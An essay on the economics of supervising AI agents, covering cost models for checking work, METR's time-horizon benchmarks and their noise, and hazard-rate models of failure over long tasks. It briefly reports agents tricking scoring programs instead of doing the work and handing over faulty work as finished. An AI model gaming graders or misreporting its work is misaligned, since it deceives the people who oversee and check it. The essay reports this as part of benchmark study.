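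In the small model, the illustrative prices are $5 for the agent and $100 for the person per hour the task would take a person. The agent has a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours, meaning it has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person eight hours. That chance halves with each additional eight hours of task length.

| Length of task | Average attempts per success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
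|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 | $80 | $800 |
| 40 hours | 32 | $6,400 | $4,000 |
| 80 hours | 1,024 | $409,600 | $8,000 |

The costs are equal for tasks of about 35 hours. Halving the agent's price raises that length by only one time horizon, to about 43 hours, while doubling the time horizon raises it to about 69. So Stakenborg seems right that reliability matters more than price here. The exponential rise in costs depends on a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent is as likely to fail in the next hour of the task as in any earlier one. If the hazard rate falls as the agent gets further into a task, costs rise more slowly.

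The usual reply is that an 80-hour task can be handed over in pieces. Retries alone don't solve the problem, because the number of retries grows exponentially with the task's length. Checkpoints can, because they save the finished pieces, so a failure loses only the piece in which it happens. The 40-hour task, for example, divides into ten four-hour pieces, each of which succeeds about 71 percent of the time. If each attempt costs $20 for the agent and $100 for the check, a finished piece costs about $170 on average, and the whole task costs about $1,700, less than half the person's $4,000. A task twice as long has twice as many pieces, so cost grows in proportion to length rather than exponentially.

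This is a good reply for work that divides cleanly, but five-sixths of the $1,700 is now supervision cost, meaning the human time and money spent instructing, watching, checking and correcting an agent. Cheaper computing can only reduce the remaining sixth. The calculation also assumes that checks catch every failure. If each check misses one failure in ten, about a third of the finished projects contain at least one undetected failure. A fault in an early piece can also spoil the later ones.

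This method suits programming because software can run tests at many of the checkpoints, which costs very little. It doesn't suit planning how to enter a new market, because a wrong assumption made on the first day may go unnoticed at every checkpoint.

The comparison also assumes that a week's work is worth exactly five times a day's, which a commenter in *the scaling sequence discussion thread with toby ord* finds implausible. A finished product may be worth far more than five unconnected days of programming, so a company might accept a cost that grows faster than the length of the task.

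### What agents cost to run

The figure of $5 an hour is also open to question. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what agents cost per hour of human work on the longest tasks they can manage. He used a chart from METR, an organization that measures agents' time horizons, showing how far each model's horizon rose as METR spent more on computing. Every model's horizon eventually levelled off, and further spending barely raised it.

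Ord located each model's "sweet spot", the point on its curve with the lowest hourly cost. Costs there ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the plateau, costs were much higher. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt. Each success therefore cost about $1,050, compared with $180 for an engineer doing the same work.

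Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as horizons lengthen, which would mean that agents reach record time horizons well before tasks of that length are affordable. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have been estimates that may be several times too high. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to what current agents cost. The shape of the curves probably still holds, with an agent costing much more per hour near the limit of its ability than on easier work.

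If Ord is right about the trend, companies would keep people on the longest tasks for longer and be less willing to pay for repeated attempts. They would not check the agent's work less, because the agent costs the same with or without a check.

### Why a firm might stop short of full automation

So far the agent's success rate has been fixed. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets the firm choose how accurate a system to pay for. Good accuracy is often fairly cheap, but each further improvement needs disproportionately more data and computing. At some point the next gain in accuracy costs more than the labor it saves, so the firm stops there and people do the rest. The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

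The researchers estimated the costs of fine-tuning computer vision models, which means training existing models further for particular tasks. They combined these costs with a survey of 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy that 420 visual tasks require. To convert accuracy into hours, they assumed that people spend less time on a task as the AI removes uncertainty about the answer. For firms building their own systems, automation was worthwhile for about 11 percent of the pay for these visual tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

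The long-run conclusion is less secure than the 11 percent figure. When many firms share one system, each pays a small part of its development cost, and Li and colleagues find that the best choice then shifts towards automating most of the task. Office agents are shared this way, so a company that rents one doesn't pay for the last few points of accuracy by itself. In the model, people also handle the remaining uncertainty. This works well only if someone can tell where the uncertainty lies, and an agent that is confidently wrong doesn't hand over the right cases.

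*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives another reason why people may keep part of the work and even earn more from it. In an O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, task qualities multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so when a machine takes one, she can spend more time on the others and do them better.

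Suppose a worker has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it, and the quality of her output is the two multiplied together. If she splits the day evenly, output quality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of only 0.4, she can spend the whole day on the other, and output quality rises to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. Automation improves the output even though the machine does its task worse than she did. For the same reason, automating one task changes the value of automating the next, so firms may automate several tasks at once even when the machines improve smoothly.

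The worker's income can rise because her remaining task now limits the quality of everything else. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think that indices that count how many of a job's tasks AI could do will overstate displacement. But the gain depends on her keeping all her hours. An employer satisfied with the old quality could use the saved time to cut staff, as with the support center that needs only 87 people.

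### Who gains when agents work alone

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares whole economies with and without autonomous AI. Each person in the model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to experts, whose time is scarce. Autonomous AI can fill either role, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice, so a person must always do the work.

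An expert's time limits how many workers or agents she can support. If each request for help takes a fraction h of her time and the agents solve a share z of problems themselves, she can support 1/(h(1 − z)) of them. If h is one half, she can support about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5 percent of problems themselves, or about 13 that solve 85 percent. More reliable agents make each expert more valuable, up to a point.

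Total output is higher with autonomous AI, because a rule that AI may only advise leaves some computing power idle. But the gains go to different people:

- The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, which does routine work for them. AI that only advises competes with them instead.
- The least knowledgeable do best when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their work. Autonomous AI harms them if it is only as good as routine workers, but can help them if it is as good as experts.
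- People whose knowledge matches that of an autonomous AI always lose, because it is a perfect substitute for them.

Ide and Talamàs's model fits the customer-support study in which novices gained the most from an AI assistant, but they warn that such findings may not extend to agents that do the work themselves. In their model, a government that required human involvement would accept lower output in return for less inequality.

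The size of that sacrifice is doubtful because their agents never do damage. An agent that can't solve a problem either passes it on or produces nothing. In the small model's terms, L is zero, so nobody needs to pay for checking, and autonomy looks better than it would in an accounts department, where errors can do damage. They also assume there is always more work to do, which rules out unemployment.

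### When skipping the check pays only the firm

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put checking at the center. The cost of having an agent do a task falls as computing grows. The cost of verifying the result equals the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the truth to emerge and divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. Comparing each cost with what a firm will pay gives four zones:

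| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Agent is not cheaper | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow because computing expands faster than human experience. Experience may even shrink as agents take over the routine work through which people build it. In their model, if agents halve that practice and no training replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of checking doubles.

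They go too far in counting only verified agent work as productive. In the small model, unchecked work is the cheapest option once the agent is reliable enough. The Salesforce agent was also worth running on leads that nobody else would have called. Multiplying the wage by the whole waiting time overstates the cost of many checks, since an experienced investor can reject a bad proposal in an afternoon.

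Catalini and colleagues make a stronger point about incentives. Suppose an undetected failure costs $20,000 in total, but the firm that runs the agent bears only $2,000 and its customers or the public bear the rest. At a 95 percent success rate, dropping the check saves the firm $28 a job but leaves everyone, including the firm, $782 worse off in total. The firm will stop checking when the success rate reaches about 93 percent, but it should wait until about 99.4 percent. They recommend liability rules and compulsory insurance, which would make the firm bear more of the loss.

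AI could also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because an AI checker may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. Suppose an AI check costs $5 and the firm believes it catches 90 percent of failures, but it catches only half. If a missed failure costs $20,000 and the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, the firm expects to pay $143 a job. The actual expected cost is $535, compared with $238 with a human checker.

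Yet if the loss is only $2,000, the same flawed AI check lowers the true cost to $85, less than with a human check or no check. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots are a large problem but don't measure them. Their warning therefore applies mainly where losses are large and nobody has tested what the AI checker misses.

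## Benchmark tests of how long a task agents can finish

Whether checking an agent's work is worthwhile depends largely on how often the agent succeeds, and agents succeed less often on longer tasks. METR measures how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its chart of time horizons is probably the best-known evidence of how fast agents are improving.

### How METR measures a time horizon

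From January 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as pass or fail.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By that standard, the accountant's 300 payments are closer to 300 short tasks than to one two-day task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

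The measurement then has three steps.

1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR discards their failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one success in an hour and another in four hours give a human time of two hours. For 29 percent of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure.
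2. The agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

The formula for the curve is:

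success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and b separately for each agent.

An agent's time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in a few hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less information and often write a program in one go.

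A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, some of which a model completes reliably and others it reliably fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In that study, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

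Retries therefore help less than they would if failures were independent, but supervision is easier to target. A company that learns which jobs its agent reliably gets right can check only the others.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's fit gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. The two are far apart because the success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter. A value of b around 0.6 reproduces both figures, and at that value, halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The odds are even at 12 hours, 1.5 to 1 at six hours and 2.3 to 1 at three hours. They reach 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate, when the task is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon.

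The ratio of 80% to 50% horizons differs between models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the original study, found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

The 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to what work people can leave unchecked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is right about this in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, where he calls 50 percent a low bar. His claim that a graph based on it doesn't address reliability at all is too strong, since the same curve yields the 80 percent horizon. In the example of the four-hour job with a $2,000 loss, dropping the check became cheapest at a success rate of about 93 percent. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.6 reaches 93 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 20 seconds.

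Those last two figures extrapolate the curve further than METR does. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. The 20-second figure is probably also too low, because a few odd failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve.

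Another argument against using any fixed success rate is that the people who would otherwise do the work also fail. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts, and some of METR's paid workers failed longer tasks. Because METR discards those failures, it compares an agent that succeeds half the time with a person who is treated as always succeeding. A fairer test might measure the task length at which the agent fails as often as a skilled person does.

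*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) makes a partial correction by including failed human attempts when estimating how long each task takes, which raised agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Matching people's failure rate wouldn't make an agent as safe to leave unsupervised, because a person who can't finish a job will often say so, whereas an agent may hand over faulty work as finished.

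### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161) on the new suite, compared with 165 days (129 to 211) on the old one.

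Some of that apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The new suite cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
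| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | Too long for the suite to measure reliably |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | |

The first three rows are METR's January estimates. In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

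By spring, the best agents were close to the limit of what METR's suite could measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement online when Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, it warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

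The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20 and presented METR's evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

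That is a doubling time of about 110 days, a little shorter than the 131 days METR had measured since 2023 and longer than the 89 days it had measured since 2024. The longer tasks therefore seem to continue the earlier trend rather than show a new acceleration. The working week is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. If the 80% horizon is still five to ten times shorter, it would be between four and eight hours. That would be a large advance on Opus 4.6's 70 minutes in February, but agents would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

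### How firm the numbers are

METR had timed people on only five of the old suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures to show where its ability ended. This is why its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

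A few tasks can change a record time horizon by hours. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private so that AI companies can't train models on them. In a March 2026 review of its method, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than the model before it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks the success was real and that the drop illustrates how noisy results from a small set of tasks are.

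The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at 20 hours could therefore easily take five hours, or 80. The longest estimates in any noisy list are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the best agents. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, but METR says it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

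The choice of curve also matters because a logistic curve can give an agent a shorter time horizon when its results improve. As a test, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with a perfect record. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and reversed both effects.

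Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. METR replies that these results mostly stay inside the published intervals. They do, but partly because the intervals are so wide. The change at 80 percent matters more for deciding how much to trust an agent, and it favors the agent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that no horizon curve alone can show whether an agent is more likely to fail early or late in a task.

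The growth rate of these horizons is much better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's workers were all unusually fast or unusually slow, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. The main exception would be an error that grows with task length. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, for example, long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

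### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains in ability. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to finish it, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as the same improvement as going from 30 minutes to five hours.

They dropped the assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all the agents that had tried it. They then fitted a flexible curve of difficulty against human time. The curve is close to METR's straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A half-hour task in METR's suite is therefore hardly more difficult for an agent than a two-minute one. An agent that could do the two-minute tasks needed only a small improvement to do the half-hour ones, and its time horizon would then increase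 sharply.

Their models predicted results on held-out task families better than METR's method did on all 12 measures. The largest corrections were for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range current agents passed long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their ability estimates directly, without converting them into human time, the result looked almost the same as METR's chart.

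The finding matters more as a warning about longer tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered. A modest improvement in the underlying model could raise horizons from a week to a month if difficulty levels off again, while a large improvement in agents could hardly move them if difficulty rises steeply.

In some kinds of work, how long a task takes a human may not predict whether an agent will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found only a weak relationship on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found little relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time doesn't predict success, it isn't useful to say that an agent can do four-hour tasks.

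### Unfamiliar code and clean tasks

METR's workers start each task with no knowledge of the code or of earlier decisions about it. METR acknowledges that its human times therefore probably overstate how long the work takes someone who does it every day. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If an experienced employee would need a quarter of the time, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to three hours of her work. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide for a company deciding whether to give a self-contained job to an agent or a contractor, but a worse guide to replacing an employee who has worked on the same software for years.

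Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) confirms that METR recruits mainly through its staff's professional networks, though recruits must also pass a qualifying task. METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time, which shortens the human times, but their lack of context lengthens those times. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and neither is enough to justify Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark is almost uninformative. A biased sample of workers would distort the time horizons, but it couldn't easily produce a steady exponential rise over several years.

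His complaint about unrealistic tasks is more serious, and METR largely agrees with it. In METR's tasks, the goal is clear, everything needed is at hand and a program can score the answer. The tasks involve no other agents, few tight budgets and few mistakes with serious consequences. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. The average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did much worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when the work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

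METR (2026) also notes that none of the tasks in its suite require the agent to go back and forth with a person. The results therefore don't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, either with a manager's usual feedback or with none. This is a large gap for the dispute about supervision, because the benchmark compares agents working alone with people working alone and can't show how much better an agent would do with a few minutes of help. The accountant's agent needed one fact about a second delivery, and METR's suite doesn't test whether an agent would think to ask for it.

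METR responds to the criticism that its tests are too narrow by saying that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons themselves differed a great deal. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent that can do a week of programming might therefore manage only minutes of some other jobs, and a company can't tell from the chart which jobs those are. Even within AI research, the difference looks large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons far exceed those on companies' real work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on fewer than half of OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

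### The judgment tasks

METR's November update partly addressed this criticism by including tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

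The significance of the first result depends on how often the same researchers would call a colleague's proposal useful, since most ideas for new tests are probably not worth building. Two kinds of task, drawn from AI research and philosophy, are also weak evidence about judgment in office work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

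The way agents are trained is a plausible reason for the gap. AI companies improve them largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A program also has to score METR's older tasks, so the benchmark may have measured agents mostly on the kind of work that their training improves fastest.

Scoring an argument is also close to what a supervisor does when she decides whether to accept an agent's report. If models are weaker at this than at producing work that a program can test, AI checkers will take over supervision much sooner in programming than in fields where someone has to judge the quality of the work.

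## How errors accumulate over a long task

METR's curves show that agents fail more often on longer tasks. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and any of them can go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake spoils the task. It then completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, that probability rises to about 90 percent.

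The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this argument in March 2023 against language models in general, which write their answers one word fragment at a time. His slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The forecast has not held up, since agents now often finish day-long software tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that the arithmetic assumes the error rate stays the same throughout the task and the model never corrects an error.

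The standard reply, that agents can notice and repair their mistakes, is much stronger for some kinds of work than for others. If an agent errs on one step in 100 but repairs nine errors in ten before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 0.1 percent, and it completes 90 percent of the 100-step tasks. But something has to reveal the mistake. When a program crashes, the agent can see that its last change was bad, whereas the accountant's false $4,800 entry made the totals agree. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

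The same arithmetic gives a reason for optimism. An agent that is right on 99 percent of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues point out that progress on short tests can therefore seem to slow while the length of task that agents can finish grows exponentially.

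### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results, measuring a task by the time a person needs for it instead of by its steps. He assumed a constant hazard rate, with the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

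This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of nine minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. The model also explains why an agent with a one-day horizon can't reach a two-day horizon just by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

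Ord's curve fitted METR's March 2025 data about as well as METR's own, with one free parameter instead of two, though he did no formal statistical comparison. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can end the attempt, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. The people METR timed did better than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, that implies a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but theirs was above 20 percent.

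*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, assumes instead that a long task is about as hard as its hardest part. Longer tasks have more parts, so they are more likely to include a very hard one. Under simple assumptions, the success rate is then h/(h + t), which is METR's formula with b equal to 1. In METR's 2025 data, the fitted values of b for AI models ranged from about 0.7 to 1.1, so this model also fits reasonably well. According to the post, the constant-hazard model omits recovery from small errors, and the hardest-part model omits failures on the easier parts.

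The value of occasional supervision depends on how the risk of failure is spread across the task. If every step is equally likely to fail, a person who helps with one step in a hundred barely changes the outcome. If the outcome depends on the hardest part, a few minutes of help with that part could save the whole task.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, k, for how the hazard changes:

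success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the agent's progress through the task doubles.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the models give quite different answers away from the 50 percent mark:

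| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Falling hazard (Weibull, k = 0.6) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Hardest part decides (b = 1) | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |

A falling hazard would therefore mean higher success rates on very long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. The three-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives 99% horizons about one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and both fit the data about equally well, so he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. That makes it hard to decide whether to stop checking an agent's work. In the earlier example of a four-hour job with a $20,000 loss, leaving the agent alone became cheapest only at a success rate of about 99.4 percent, a level at which horizon estimates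 are this uncertain.

### Why the curve can't settle it

In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao objected in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's result doesn't show what Ord took it to show. A time-horizon curve compares different tasks, so it mixes how the risk changes during a task with how tasks differ from one another.

Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a constant hazard, with a half-life of one hour, on the other half. It succeeds on 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 percent of two-hour tasks and about 56 percent of three-hour tasks. These rates imply that the average risk of failure among surviving attempts falls from 25 percent in the first hour to 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. The average falls, even though the hazard is constant within every task, because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early and the surviving attempts are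 mostly on easy ones. Anyone who reads the curve as progress through a typical task will wrongly infer that the risk falls as the agent works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao proves that any METR curve with b of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks in which the hazard rises. Hamilton's 0.6 is therefore only a lower limit on k within a task, and better measurements of the same curve wouldn't determine its actual value.

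Running the same task more than once can show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on particular tasks, which its average success rate does not reveal. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If every attempt is an independent coin toss, two attempts at the same task both succeed 25 percent of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both attempts succeed 50 percent of the time.

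If the hazard is constant, two clean runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one clean run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a long task is more likely to produce a failure than a fresh first hour, so two clean short runs are more likely than one clean long run. If it falls, one clean long run is more likely than two clean short ones. Zhao's test therefore compares the ordinary 50% horizon with the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time. If the second is more than half as long as the first, the hazard is rising. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest is the extreme case of a rising hazard. On this reading, each task has a breaking point that the agent always reaches and never passes.

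Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs, covering 33 models on the original task suite and 20 on the January 2026 suite. He found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results suggested a rising hazard, even when he compared only runs that METR had started at different times, which reduces the effect of shared technical faults.

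On the newer suite, the answer depended on where the human times came from. Results for nine of the ten strongest models pointed to a rising hazard when the analysis included all the tasks, but none did when it included only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. Attempts at the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. A two-hour task must also be equivalent to a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so the apparent rise could mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents increases faster than the time people need to complete them.

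Ord's revision now looks less secure than it did in February, but Zhao hasn't established the opposite. The answer would affect when a supervisor should check on an agent. If the hazard falls over the task, she should check early, because an agent that survives the first hour will probably finish. If it rises, she should check later or start a fresh agent partway through.

### Whether an agent succeeds every time

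Repeated runs also measure whether an agent that did a job correctly in November will do it correctly again in December, which matters directly to companies. Repeated-run reliability is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of retail tasks in a single attempt, but on only 25 percent in all eight of eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 2 percent. So the failures were partly concentrated in particular tasks, but the agent was still unpredictable on many others.

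A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, based on METR's runs of many models, estimates that the tasks an agent has an even chance of completing four times in a row are about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than those it has an even chance of completing once. If that ratio holds for current agents, an agent with an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours would have the same chance of completing a task of about 17 hours four times in a row.

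The most thorough study of consistency is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format and made software tools fail at random.

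Researchers conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents generally handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to reworded instructions.

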